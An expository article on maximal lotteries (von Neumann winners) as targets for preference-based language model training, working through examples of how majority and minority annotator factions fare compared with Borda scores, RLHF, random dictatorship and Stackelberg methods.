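# Minority annotator groups under maximal lotteries and von Neumann winners

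## Pairwise votes, maximal lotteries and Borda scores

Maximal lotteries is a voting rule that returns a probability distribution over the options instead of a single winner. It dates from the 1960s and comes from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn conflicting preferences into one decision. The rule is relevant to language models because developers train them partly on votes. Annotators mark the better of two responses to the same prompt, and a training procedure turns many of these judgments into one standard for what the model should say.

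When annotators agree, any sensible way of combining their marks produces about the same model, but when they disagree, the method determines whose preferred response the model gives. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the standard method treats conflicting marks as noisy readings of a single truth. If the annotators actually hold different views, combining their marks is closer to an election than to statistical estimation, and the losing side may be a sizeable minority.

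### Margins, winners and cycles

Fix one prompt and a short list of possible responses to it. Write P(y ≻ y′) for the fraction of annotators who prefer response y to response y′. The margin of y over y′ is that fraction minus the reverse one:

M(y,y′) = P(y ≻ y′) − P(y′ ≻ y).

If 60% of annotators prefer y and 40% prefer y′, then M(y,y′) is 0.2 and M(y′,y) is −0.2. Every response has margin 0 against itself. These margins are the only input to the maximal lottery, so it doesn't depend on how strongly annotators feel or on which annotators cast which votes.

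A faction is a group of annotators who all rank the responses the same way. An example adapted from *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (2021), with annotators in place of voters, has 900 annotators and three responses. From best to worst, one faction of 300 ranks the responses a, b, c, another 300 rank them a, c, b, and the last 300 rank them b, c, a. Annotators prefer a to b by 600 to 300, and a to c by the same count, so a has a margin of 1/3 over each rival. This makes a the Condorcet winner, the response that a majority prefers to each of the others in a pairwise comparison.

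There may be no such response. Suppose faction A ranks the responses a, b, c, faction B ranks them b, c, a, and faction C ranks them c, a, b, with a third of the annotators in each. Factions A and C both prefer a to b, factions A and B both prefer b to c, and factions B and C both prefer c to a. Each of those majorities is two thirds, which gives these margins:

| Margin of | over a | over b | over c |
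|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1/3 | −1/3 |
| b | −1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| c | 1/3 | −1/3 | 0 |

This is a Condorcet cycle: majorities prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a. Each annotator's ranking is consistent, and the inconsistency appears only when the rankings are combined. Whichever single response the model always gives, two thirds of the annotators prefer a particular alternative to it.

### The maximal lottery

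The model can avoid this problem by randomising. Let p be a distribution that gives each response y probability p(y). Its expected margin against a fixed response y′ is the sum of p(y)·M(y,y′) over all y. A maximal lottery is a distribution whose expected margin is at least zero against every response. With p as a row vector and M as the matrix of margins, this condition is p·M ≥ 0 in every entry. It is enough to check single responses, because the margin against a mixture is an average of the margins against its parts. If no single response beats p, no other distribution does either.

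In the cycle, the distribution (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) passes. Against a, the three terms are 1/3·0 for a itself, 1/3·(−1/3) for b and 1/3·(1/3) for c, which sum to zero. The columns for b and c also sum to zero. An even split between a and b fails because it scores 1/2·0 + 1/2·(−1/3) = −1/6 against a, so annotators would on average prefer a model that always answers a.

A distribution with this property always exists, which can be shown using a two-player game. Each player secretly picks a response, and the second player pays the first the margin of the first player's response over the second's. One player's gain is the other's loss, so the game is zero-sum. By the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value v if the players may randomise. The first player can secure at least v on average whatever the opponent does, and the opponent can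 hold the first player to v. Because M(y,y′) = −M(y′,y), swapping the players' roles leaves the game unchanged but turns v into −v, so v must be zero. The first player therefore has a distribution that averages at least zero against every response, and that distribution is a maximal lottery. If both players use it, neither can gain by switching, so it is a Nash equilibrium.

If a response a is the Condorcet winner, every other response has a negative margin against it. Any distribution that puts some probability on the others therefore has a negative expected margin against a and fails the same condition. The only maximal lottery gives a with certainty, so the answer for the 900 annotators is always a.

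Software can find a maximal lottery quickly by linear programming, and there is usually only one. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) notes that an odd number of annotators with strict rankings always produces exactly one. With an even number, there can be several. For example, when annotators choosing between two responses split evenly, every mixture of the two is a maximal lottery.

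It would be hard to persuade people to choose a president by lot. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, think lotteries are more acceptable when a group makes the same kind of choice repeatedly, such as when software picks the next song on an internet radio station. They add that the probabilities can also be read as shares of time or money. Language models fit the case of repeated choice fairly well. A model already draws its response from a probability distribution, and many users may send it much the same prompt, so a probability of 1/3 means that roughly one user in three sees that response.

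### One object, several names

Germain Kreweras published a version of this rule in 1965 that used only the direction of each majority, so a 51% majority counted the same as a 99% one. Fishburn (1984), in *Probabilistic Social Choice Based on Simple Voting Comparisons*, developed the idea in more detail, and the term "maximal lottery" comes from him. His abstract describes a lottery that is "socially as preferred as every other lottery". He allowed a family of ways to convert vote counts into payoffs, including Kreweras's version and the plain margin. Rivest and Shen, in *An Optimal Single-Winner Preferential Voting System Based on Game Theory*, later proposed the plain-margin version for elections under the name "GT method". According to Brandl and colleagues, economists, political scientists and mathematicians also rediscovered variants of the rule.

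Machine learning researchers arrived at the same idea through work on search engines. A search engine can show a user a blend of two candidate rankings and observe which one the user's clicks favour, but it gets no absolute score for either. Researchers call this learning problem "dueling bandits", and most early work on it assumed that a Condorcet winner exists. In *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) dropped that assumption. Their goal was a randomised choice that beats or ties every alternative, which they named the von Neumann winner. The definition is again p·M ≥ 0, with expected duel outcomes in place of margins.

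The concept then entered the theory of training on human preferences. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, took the von Neumann winner as the target for preferences that no reward score can represent, and cited both Kreweras and Dudík. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call the same concept the Minimax Winner. The names are interchangeable for most purposes, but a result about the Kreweras version may not hold for the version with margins.

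### Borda scores, RLHF and NLHF

The Borda score is an older alternative to maximal lotteries. Jean-Charles de Borda, a contemporary of Condorcet, proposed ranking options by how well they do on average. With pairwise votes, a response's Borda score is the probability that a random annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn response, counting a comparison with itself as a tie. The score favors broadly acceptable responses, so one that nobody ranks first can still score highest if enough people rank it fairly high.

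The Borda score depends on where the comparison responses come from. In the equal-thirds cycle, all three responses score 1/2 if each is equally likely to serve as the comparison. If the pool contains b twice, say because the model generated the same answer two times, the scores become about 0.54 for a, 0.50 for b and 0.46 for c. Response a now wins, although no annotator's preferences have changed. Under the maximal lottery, the two copies of b split the one-third probability that b had alone, and a and c keep theirs. Dudík and colleagues counted this as a reason to prefer the von Neumann winner. The protection covers only exact copies. Halpern and colleagues warn that a near-copy can shift the lottery however slight the difference, and language models mostly produce near-copies.

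Borda scores and maximal lotteries correspond to two ways of training a model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method, uses the votes to fit a single reward score for each response, then trains the model to produce responses that score highly. With unlimited data and no restrictions on the reward function, these rewards rank responses in the same order as their Borda scores. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) instead trains the model toward the equilibrium of the pairwise-preference game, without a reward score. For one prompt with a finite list of responses, that equilibrium is the maximal lottery if the training objective omits the penalty used in practice to keep the model close to its starting point.

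Swamy and colleagues instead liken reward-based training to choosing the Copeland winner, the response that wins the most pairwise contests. The disagreement is mostly over the label, because their formula adds up the preference values rather than counting wins, and that sum produces the Borda order if all comparison responses are equally likely.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023), which introduced NLHF, illustrates the difference between the two methods with three types of annotator. With labels changed to match the cycle, type A always prefers a to b, type B always prefers b to c, and type C always prefers c to a. Each type is indifferent on every other pair, so its votes split evenly. The paper doesn't specify the exact shares. Suppose types A and B each make up 35% of the annotators and type C makes up 30%. Then a beats b by a margin of 0.35, b beats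 c by 0.35, and c beats a by 0.30. If each response is equally likely to be compared with either of the other two, the Borda scores are 0.5125 for a, 0.5 for b and 0.4875 for c. A model that maximises the fitted reward will therefore always answer a, although a leads b by only 1.25 percentage points. The maximal lottery assigns probabilities of 35% to a, 30% to b and 35% to c.

The two targets also react differently to small changes in the mix of annotators. If type C grows until it is slightly larger than either of the other two, the reward-maximising model switches from always choosing a to always choosing c, while the lottery's probabilities shift by a few percentage points.

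Munos and colleagues conclude that in this situation the equilibrium is better aligned with the diversity of human preferences. That seems right, but the lottery's probabilities are not proportional to support. The response favoured by type C, the smallest group, gets 35%, while the one favoured by type B, a larger group, gets 30%. The preferences in the example also form a cycle, which is when a maximal lottery has to spread its probability.

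### A minority's favourite

Swamy and colleagues give an example with four options, three of them in a cycle, where the equilibrium puts a probability of one third on each of those three and zero on the fourth. They conclude more generally that randomising cannot keep everyone happy all the time but never leaves a significant part of the population consistently unhappy. That is a fair description of what happens in a cycle, but it is false as a claim about the rule. In the counterexample with 900 annotators, the lottery picks option a with certainty, although 300 people, a third of the total, rank it last.

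The support of a lottery is the set of responses to which it gives positive probability. In the 900-annotator example, b is outside the support, even though 600 of the 900 annotators prefer it to c. A model trained exactly to this target would never answer b, no matter how many users sent the prompt. The procedure does count the votes of the 300 annotators who rank b first, and these votes reduce a's lead over each rival from 1 to 1/3. But the result is the same as the other 600 would have produced alone.

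Under random dictatorship, by contrast, b would appear a third of the time. This rule draws one annotator at random and returns that person's favourite, so each response's probability equals the share of annotators who rank it first.

Whether a response that only a minority ranks first receives positive probability under a maximal lottery depends on more than the size of the minority. In both the equal-thirds cycle and the 900-annotator example, a third of the annotators rank the responses b, c, a. Their favourite, b, has probability 1/3 in the cycle and zero in the 900-annotator example. The only difference between the two cases is that another faction ranks the responses c, a, b in the cycle and a, c, b in the 900-annotator example. This swap of the faction's top two responses changes the probability of b, even though every faction ranks b in the same position in both cases.

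## Two factions: why the smaller one gets nothing

If the annotators form only two factions, the larger faction's favourite gets probability 1 and the smaller faction's favourite gets 0, whether the split is 90 to 10 or 501 to 499. Neither faction's lower choices affect the result.

### Why the majority's favourite takes everything

Suppose faction A makes up a share α of the annotators, where α is above 1/2, and ranks response a first. Faction B makes up the rest and ranks b first. Let y be any response other than a. Everyone in A prefers a to y, so P(a ≻ y) is at least α, and at most 1 − α of the annotators prefer y to a. The margin is therefore

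M(a,y) ≥ α − (1 − α) = 2α − 1,

which is above zero. It equals 2α − 1 if faction B prefers y to a, and rises to 1 if B agrees with A. Since y could be any rival, a is the Condorcet winner, and the only maximal lottery gives it probability 1.

The proof uses only A's first choice. The result holds even if A's members disagree about every other response, and however the remaining annotators rank the responses. The result is a special case of a theorem by Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*. They show that if no two responses tie, an equilibrium that always gives the same response exists exactly when there is a Condorcet winner, and it is then the only equilibrium.

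In a 60/40 example with a compromise response m, faction A, with 60%, ranks the responses a, m, b, and faction B ranks them b, m, a. Response a beats both m and b by 0.2. Suppose a developer has the model mirror the annotators by answering a 60% of the time and b 40% of the time. Against a model that always answers a, this mixture scores 0.6·0 + 0.4·(−0.2) = −0.08. A maximal lottery must score at least zero, so this mixture does not qualify. With a split of 50.1 to 49.9, a's margin shrinks to 0.002, but a mixture in those proportions scores about −0.001, which is below zero, so a still gets probability 1.

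The compromise m loses to a by 0.2, the same margin as b, even though everyone in B prefers m to a and everyone in A prefers m to b. The margin would be the same if A thought m almost as good as a and B found a intolerable, because the votes record only which response each annotator prefers. At 60/40, Borda-like averaging can pick something other than a.

In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment on Gemma 2 2b, a small language model. They invented a population in which 60% of people rank the colours blue, red, green and 40% rank them red, green, blue, and drew 2,048 comparisons from it. They then trained the model to name a favourite colour, using a self-play method that aims at the maximal lottery. The model's probability of answering "blue" ended close to one, whether or not green was an option, while standard RLHF switched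 between blue and red depending on whether green was available. The experiment shows that training can reach the maximal lottery under easy conditions, since the researchers computed the preferences directly from the invented votes and set the penalty for departing from the original model to zero.

A model that has lost its variety in training is often said to suffer from "preference collapse". Halpern and colleagues describe this as an effect of strong optimisation that occurs even when the learned reward would support a wider range of responses. With two factions, weaker optimisation would only hide the problem, because the exact target already gives a faction with 60% support 100% of the answers.

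### The jump at one half

When the split is exactly 50/50, the proof fails because 2α − 1 is zero. Two responses tie if the factions disagree about which is better, and if the factions agree, the response they both prefer wins by a margin of 1. A response is dominated if both factions prefer some other response to it.

The maximal lotteries are exactly the mixtures of undominated responses. Each response in such a mixture has a margin of 0 or 1 against any rival, so the mixture's average margin can't be negative, which makes it a maximal lottery. Conversely, suppose a mixture gives some probability to a dominated response d. Both factions prefer some undominated response u to d. No response has a positive margin against u, and d has a margin of −1 against it, so the mixture's average margin against u is negative and it isn't maximal.

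In the example with a, m and b, none of the three responses is dominated, so the model would satisfy the definition if it always gave the same one or chose at random between any of them. The rule excludes only responses that everyone agrees are worse than some alternative. Without a further principle for choosing among the rest, the choice depends on what the software happens to return.

Liu and colleagues exclude ties by assumption. Maura-Rivero and colleagues define majority consistency as always choosing a response that at least half of the population ranks first. If exactly half rank a first and the other half rank b first, this would require choosing both, so the definition only works if "at least half" is changed to "more than half".

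Ties may be rare, but the lottery changes abruptly on either side of one. Suppose 501 of 1,000 annotators are in faction A and 499 are in faction B. If two annotators move from A to B, the probability of b goes from 0 to 1. In the earlier cycle among three types of annotator, a small change moved the lottery by only a few percentage points.

When there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery doesn't change with B's share unless that share reaches one half. Increasing the share from 10% to 49% leaves b at zero. In a cycle, the sizes of the margins do matter, and *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) illustrates how the lottery can shift between nearby mixes of comparisons even when no majority reverses.

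### When the majority is divided

Now suppose the 60% have two favourites, a1 and a2, with half of them behind each. The smaller faction, with 40%, still ranks b first, and b is now the most common first choice. What happens to b depends on where the two halves of the majority place it:

| Share of annotators | b last for the whole majority | b second for the whole majority |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | a1, a2, b | a1, b, a2 |
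| 30% | a2, a1, b | a2, b, a1 |
| 40% | b, a1, a2 | b, a1, a2 |
| Response with probability 1 | a1 | b |

When the majority ranks b last, both a1 and a2 beat b by 60 to 40. The majority is evenly divided between a1 and a2, and the 40% all prefer a1, so a1 beats a2 by 70 to 30. Because a1 beats both rivals, it gets probability 1. If the 40% had ranked a2 above a1, a2 would have won instead. The minority therefore decides which of the majority's responses the model gives, but its own response, b, gets probability 0.

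A united minority of any size can decide between a1 and a2 if the other annotators are evenly split. If the split is uneven, the minority decides whenever its share is larger than the difference between the two sides. For example, if the sides have 35% and 25%, the remaining 40% can choose either response because 40% is more than the 10-point difference.

When the majority ranks b second, the 30% who favour a2 join the 40% in preferring b to a1, so b beats a1 by 70 to 30. It beats a2 by the same margin, because the 30% who favour a1 also prefer b to a2. This time b gets probability 1 and the majority's favourites, a1 and a2, get 0, however the 40% rank those two.

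In both columns, 30% of annotators rank a1 first, 30% rank a2 first and 40% rank b first. The columns differ in whether the 60% who favor a1 or a2 all rank both above b. If they do, they are a solid majority, which is a group of more than half the annotators who all rank every response in some set above every response outside it. Here the set contains a1 and a2, so each of them beats b however the other 40% rank the responses.

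Therefore b has probability zero even if a1 and a2 tie. One of the two, say a1, beats or ties the other and also beats b, so any lottery with some probability on b has a negative expected margin against a1. The minority's votes can only affect how the probability is divided between a1 and a2.

In the right-hand column, each half of the majority prefers b to the other half's favourite. The 60% don't all dislike the same option, so they are a majority only in that none of them ranks b first. If only one half ranks b second, the result depends on how the 40% order a1 and a2, and the pairwise majorities can form a cycle.

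### Should a minority get nothing?

Maura-Rivero and colleagues defend giving the smaller faction nothing because they think a collective decision should produce the response that a majority prefers. They count RLHF's failure to do so as a reason to replace it. Always answering a also gives more people their favourite response. At 60/40, it satisfies 60% of annotators, while answering a 60% of the time and b 40% of the time satisfies 52% on average (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). But the gain shrinks as the split approaches even, and at 50.1/49.9 it is about a tenth of a percentage point.

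Maximal lotteries can also be defended on average welfare. In a model by Halpern and colleagues, each annotator privately values every response between 0 and 1, and votes with some noise. They judge a rule by the ratio of the highest average value any policy could achieve to the average value of the policy the rule chooses, in the worst case consistent with the votes. When votes follow values closely, no rule that uses only anonymous pairwise votes has a better worst-case ratio than the maximal lottery, and the Borda winner's ratio can be about twice as bad.

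This is an advantage over Borda, but the majority's favourite isn't necessarily the better response. Suppose, ignoring noise, that A values a at 0.6 and b at 0.5, while B values a at 0 and b at 1. At 60/40, the average value is 0.36 for a and 0.70 for b, yet the lottery always picks a. The votes would be the same if A were the faction that cared intensely, so votes alone can't distinguish the two cases.

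Kenneth May's theorem is a further argument for majority rule. It shows that with two options, majority rule is the only deterministic rule that always gives a result, treats voters alike, treats options alike, and lets one changed vote break a tie. Saunders (2010), in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, objects that the theorem leaves out lotteries by assumption. The objection has some force here, since a language model already samples its answers.

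Saunders's main objection to majority rule concerns permanent minorities. If five of nine voters always vote together, the other four can vote but never affect the outcome. He compares asking them to accept majority rule to asking them to settle a disagreement with a biased coin. In another example, three quarters of a society care only about economic efficiency and one quarter cares about beauty and the environment. They face four decisions on matters such as pollution and tree planting, and it seems unfair for the larger group to win all four. Tossing a coin for each decision would overcorrect, giving the smaller group half of the decisions on average. Saunders thinks a fair share is closer to one in four, and proposes deciding by a single vote drawn at random, a method also known as random dictatorship.

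He agrees that majority rule usually works well if majorities change from one issue to the next, because people who lose one vote can expect to win others. For a language model, the equivalent question is whether the same annotators lose on prompt after prompt. Suppose there are 1,000 prompts, each with a 60/40 split. If the splits are unrelated, a typical annotator's favourite wins on about 600 of them. If the same two factions face each other every time, A's favourites win on all 1,000 and B's on none. The maximal lottery gives the same result in both cases, because it treats each prompt separately and ignores who cast which vote.

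The majority can't easily fix this itself, even if it wants to. Saunders points out that members of a majority who think the minority should sometimes win have no way to coordinate on when to vote with it. Annotators are in a worse position, since they choose the better of two responses and can't indicate that the one they rejected should sometimes appear.

Some political theorists go further than Saunders and argue that majority rule conflicts with equality. Abizadeh, in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy*, accepts that majority rule meets the usual formal conditions of equality, but argues that those conditions overlook the power that comes from numbers. In machine learning, *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes a standard under which a group can guarantee that its favourite is chosen only if it includes the entire population, whereas under the maximal lottery any group larger than half can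 do so.

The objection is much weaker for factual questions. If there is a right answer, and annotators judge independently and are each more likely than not to find it, the majority is more likely to be right than any one of them. Giving the minority's answer 40% of the time would then mostly add errors. Saunders limits his proposal to conflicts of interest in which no option is terrible, and excludes purely factual disputes. He also denies that it commits anyone to giving extremists a turn, since an unjust policy should be rejected for its injustice, however many people vote for it. Liu and colleagues similarly worry most about giving a single answer when the prompt asks for an opinion.

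A divided majority also changes what the minority can complain about. The four voters in Saunders's group of nine have no influence, because the other five always agree. The 40% who choose between a1 and a2 have a good deal of influence and may care which one wins, but the model still never gives the answer they think best.

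## Three factions: cycles, middle positions and shared second choices

When no faction has a majority, a faction's favourite needs votes from other factions to win. Suppose factions A, B and C rank a, b and c first and have shares α, β and γ, each below one half. Second choices matter as much as size. A faction with 10% of the annotators can have its favourite chosen every time, and a faction with 35% can have its favourite chosen less often than a faction with 20%.

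### The third faction decides each pair

Everyone in A prefers a to b, and everyone in B prefers b to a, so faction C decides between them. If C prefers a, then a wins with the votes of A and C, a majority of 1 − β of the annotators, and its margin over b is 1 − 2β. If C prefers b, then b wins by 1 − 2α. In the same way, faction B decides between a and c, and faction A decides between b and c. Even a faction with 2% of the annotators decides between the other two factions' favourites when those factions have 49% each.

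If a, b and c are the only responses, a faction decides its pair through its second choice. Each faction has two possible second choices, which makes eight patterns:

| A's second choice | B's second choice | C's second choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | a | a | a beats both rivals |
| c | a | a | a beats both rivals |
| b | a | b | b beats both rivals |
| b | c | b | b beats both rivals |
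| c | c | a | c beats both rivals |
| c | c | b | c beats both rivals |
| b | c | a | cycle: a beats b, b beats c, c beats a |
| c | a | b | cycle: a beats c, c beats b, b beats a |

Six patterns have a Condorcet winner, and in each the winner is the response that two factions rank second. The two cycles occur when the three factions all have different second choices. The factions' shares don't affect the table as long as each is below one half.

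Two of the eight patterns produce a cycle, but a quarter of prompts would do so only if each faction chose its second response by an independent coin toss. Responses usually resemble one another in ways that make some second choices much more likely.

### A small faction in the middle

Suppose three responses lie on a political spectrum, with a on the left, b in the middle and c on the right. Factions A and C each have 45% of the annotators, and faction B has 10%. Faction A ranks the responses a, b, c, faction C ranks them c, b, a, and faction B ranks b first. Response b beats a by 55 to 45 because factions B and C both prefer it, and it beats c by the same margin. The maximal lottery therefore gives b probability 1, although only 10% of annotators rank it first. Random dictatorship would select b 10% of the time.

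*Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice* (2017) gives the general rule. It applies when the annotators can be lined up so that, for any two responses, those who prefer one are all to the left of those who prefer the other. With an odd number of annotators, the middle annotator's favourite is the Condorcet winner. With an even number, there is a Condorcet winner only if the two middle annotators share a favourite. Among 100 annotators split 45/10/45, the 50th and 51st both belong to B, so they share a favourite.

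B wins because it is in the middle. With shares of 49%, 2% and 49%, b still gets all the probability. If the 10% faction instead sits at the far left, with A between it and C, a beats c by 55 to 45 and beats b by 90 to 10, so b gets none. Even with B in the middle, a gets all the probability if A grows to an outright majority, such as 51%.

Instant-runoff voting can eliminate a candidate like b, because it drops the candidate with the fewest first-place votes and passes those ballots to the voters' next choices. *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* (2026) gives an example in which candidates A, B and C receive 180, 170 and 130 first-place votes. C is the Condorcet winner, meaning it would beat either rival head to head, but it is eliminated first and B wins by 240 to 230. *The Australian Vote* (2025) shows that a Condorcet winner with more than a third of the first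 preferences always wins under this system, while one with fewer can finish third and be eliminated. A maximal lottery always selects the Condorcet winner when there is one, regardless of how many first preferences it has.

As with two factions, the lottery ignores how strongly annotators feel. If every annotator values their favourite at 1 and their last choice at 0, b averages 0.82 when A and C value it at 0.8. When A and C value it at 0.2, b averages only 0.28, while a and c each average at least 0.45, but the lottery still picks b.

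### What the cycle gives each faction

Now suppose the second choices form a cycle:

- Faction A, with share α, ranks the responses a, b, c.
- Faction B, with share β, ranks them b, c, a.
- Faction C, with share γ, ranks them c, a, b.

By the third-faction rule, a beats b by 1 − 2β, b beats c by 1 − 2γ, and c beats a by 1 − 2α. The three margins add up to 3 − 2(α + β + γ), which is 1.

Against a, b and c in turn, the condition p·M ≥ 0 requires

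(1 − 2α)·p(c) ≥ (1 − 2β)·p(b),

(1 − 2β)·p(a) ≥ (1 − 2γ)·p(c),

(1 − 2γ)·p(b) ≥ (1 − 2α)·p(a).

If any probability were zero, these conditions would force the other two to be zero as well, which is impossible. All three responses therefore have positive probability, as Liu and colleagues also find for any cycle of three responses. Multiplying the left-hand sides together gives the same product as multiplying the right-hand sides, so none of the inequalities can be strict. The probabilities of a, b and c are then in the ratio (1 − 2γ) : (1 − 2α) : (1 − 2β). Those terms already sum to 1, so

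p(a) = 1 − 2γ, p(b) = 1 − 2α, p(c) = 1 − 2β.

Each response's probability equals the margin between the other two. If factions A, B and C have shares of 45%, 35% and 20%, a gets 0.60, b gets 0.10 and c gets 0.30. Faction C is the smallest, but its favourite appears three times as often as faction B's.

The factor of three comes from the contests with a. Response b loses to a by 0.30, and c beats a by only 0.10. To avoid losing on average to a model that always answers a, the lottery must give c at least three times as much probability as b.

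The formula also shows how far each favourite departs from its faction's share. Since the shares sum to 1,

p(a) − α = β − γ,

p(b) − β = γ − α,

p(c) − γ = α − β.

To get a response's probability in the lottery, start with its faction's share, add the share of the faction whose favourite it beats, and subtract the share of the faction whose favourite beats it. Response a beats b, the favourite of 35% of annotators, and loses to c, the favourite of 20%, so its probability is 15 percentage points above its faction's share. The probability of b is 25 points below its faction's share, and that of c is 10 points above. The lottery is proportional only when all three factions are the same size.

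These differences can be large even when two factions are almost equal. When the factions are split 49/26/25, the probabilities are 0.50 for a, 0.02 for b and 0.48 for c, even though faction B is one percentage point larger than faction C.

Recruiting members doesn't always help a faction's favourite. If one annotator in a hundred moves from B to A in the original 45/35/20 split and adopts A's whole ranking, the probability of a stays at 0.60, while b falls to 0.08 and C's favourite, c, rises to 0.32.

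If the factions keep their sizes and favourites but switch their second choices, the cycle runs the other way. Faction A now ranks a, c, b, faction B ranks b, a, c, and faction C ranks c, b, a. The same derivation gives probabilities of 1 − 2β for a, 1 − 2γ for b and 1 − 2α for c. At 45/35/20, these are 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10, so b goes from the least likely response to the most likely.

Averaged over the two directions, the probabilities are 0.45 for a, 0.35 for b and 0.20 for c, exactly proportional to the sizes of the factions. If the same factions met on many prompts and the cycle ran each way equally often, each would get its share in the long run. There is no obvious reason to expect such a balance, and even with it, a minority would gain nothing on prompts that have a Condorcet winner.

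The formula depends on annotators having strict preferences on every pair. In the earlier example with three types of annotator, each type cared about one pair and split its votes evenly on the others. The probabilities are then β for a, γ for b and α for c. At 45/35/20, these are 0.35, 0.20 and 0.45, so the smallest faction's favourite would be the most likely answer.

### Committing to one answer

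Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, state the same formula for the same three types of annotator. They object that a policy this random may be undesirable when an application needs decisive output, and propose a game between a leader and a follower. The leader first gives an answer, then the follower sees it and replies with the answer that the largest fraction of annotators prefer to it. The leader expects this reply, so it chooses the answer whose worst defeat is narrowest.

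At 45/35/20, a loses to c by 55 to 45, b loses to a by 65 to 35, and c loses to b by 80 to 20. The leader therefore always answers a. In either direction of the cycle, the leader picks the largest faction's favourite:

| Response | Faction's share | Lottery when a beats b | Lottery when b beats a | Leader, either direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1 |
| b | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0 |
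| c | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 |

Borda-like averaging gives yet another result when a beats b: if all comparisons are equally likely, it always picks b.

Pásztor and colleagues consider a user who can ask again, although the leader's rule looks worse for minorities than the lottery for a single answer. The follower replaces a with c, and c with b, so every user sees their favourite within three answers. Independent draws from a lottery are slower, since with equal factions a given user's favourite appears within two draws 56% of the time and within three draws 70% of the time.

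With a 45/35/20 split, the difference is greater and mainly affects B. In three draws from the lottery, members of A see their favourite 94% of the time, members of C 66%, and members of B only 27%. The leader and follower do better than the lottery for all three factions if users ask twice more, but never show members of B or C their favourite if users read only the first answer.

### How easily the cycle breaks

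So far, all members of a faction have shared one second choice. Liu and colleagues also allow annotators to hold any of the six possible rankings. A cycle requires only three pairwise majorities, so members of a faction can differ somewhat in their second choices without breaking it.

When A, B and C make up 45%, 35% and 20% of annotators, the cycle can withstand much more variation in second choices within A and C than within B. For a to beat b, more than a quarter of C must rank a above b. For b to beat c, more than a third of A must rank b above c. But for c to beat a, more than six sevenths of B must rank c above a, because B and C together make up only 55%.

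Suppose that annotators making up 3 of B's 35 percentage points switch to the ranking b, a, c. The margin of c over a falls from 0.10 to 0.04, and b's probability falls from 0.10 to about 0.04. So b loses more than half of its probability because annotators who still rank it first changed their order for the other two responses. If more than 5 points of B rank a second, a beats both other responses and gets probability 1.

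The cycle also ends if one faction reaches a majority. Take 1,000 annotators, with 499 in A, 301 in B and 200 in C, and the original cyclic rankings. The lottery assigns probability 0.600 to a, 0.002 to b and 0.398 to c. If two annotators move from B to A, A has 501 members and the lottery always selects a. Faction C still has the same 200 members with the same ranking, but the probability of its favourite falls from 0.398 to zero. The probability of B's favourite falls by only 0.002.

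At exactly 50/30/20, a and c tie, so any lottery that gives a at least 0.60 and the rest to c is maximal. Brandl and colleagues treat the rule as continuous in the sense that the lotteries on both sides of a jump are maximal at the tie, but the jump is just as large for faction C.

A similar jump can occur when the groups are less uniform. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* gives an example with three chatbots and two groups of users. Among English-language users, chatbot 1 beats chatbots 2 and 3, and chatbot 2 beats chatbot 3, each by a margin of 0.6. The margins are the same among Spanish-language users, except that chatbot 3 beats chatbot 1 by 0.6. If 40% of the users are in the English-language group, the pooled margins form a cycle, and the maximal lottery gives chatbots 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of about 0.45, 0.09 and 0.45. As the English-language share rises toward one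 half, the probabilities for chatbots 1 and 3 each approach 0.50. Once the share passes one half, chatbot 1 gets a probability of 1.

### When a new response joins the list

The examples so far assume a fixed list of responses. In practice, the list depends on which responses a model happened to produce for the annotators to compare, and adding a response can create or remove a cycle.

Ghasemi, Seddighin and Seddighin (2026), in *Distortion in Online Voting*, give an example with three voters. Two prefer a to b, so the lottery gives b probability 0. A third option, c, is then added, and the voters' full rankings form the equal-thirds cycle. No voter has changed their mind about a and b, but b's probability rises from 0 to 1/3. Their version of the rule, like Kreweras's, ignores the sizes of majorities, which makes no difference when the factions are equal.

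The effect can be much larger when the factions are unequal. Suppose they split 45/35/20 and annotators compare only a and c. Faction B prefers c, so c wins by 55 to 45 and gets all the probability. Adding b to the list raises a from 0 to 0.60 and lowers c from 1 to 0.30, although b itself gets only 0.10.

This can't happen under random dictatorship. A new option can take first-place rankings from existing options but can't give them any, so no existing option becomes more likely to be chosen. Ghasemi and colleagues call this property regularity. They need it because, in their setting, options arrive one at a time and the rule must either keep its current choice or switch to the new option. A rejected option can't return, so its probability can't rise.

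Because regularity fails, adding an answer can give a minority's favourite a chance by stopping the majority's favourite from winning outright, as adding c did for b. A new answer can also win with certainty, which leaves all three factions' favourites with no chance.

### A second choice that every faction shares

Let m be a response that no faction ranks first. On a question with three contested answers, m might be a reply that describes all three and endorses none. Suppose every faction ranks its own favourite first and m second. Factions B and C then prefer m to a, so m's margin over a is 1 − 2α. Its margins over b and c are 1 − 2β and 1 − 2γ. With faction shares of 45/35/20, m wins 55 to 45, 65 to 35 and 80 to 20. Since m beats every other response, the lottery gives it probability 1.

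A maximal lottery can therefore select a compromise that nobody ranks first, as can Borda-like averaging, and both pick m in this example. The result holds however the factions rank the remaining responses. The three favourites may form a cycle, but this has no effect because m beats all of them. Liu and colleagues give a similar example, in which a fourth response beats the members of a cycle with only 53%, 52% and 51% of the vote and still receives all the probability.

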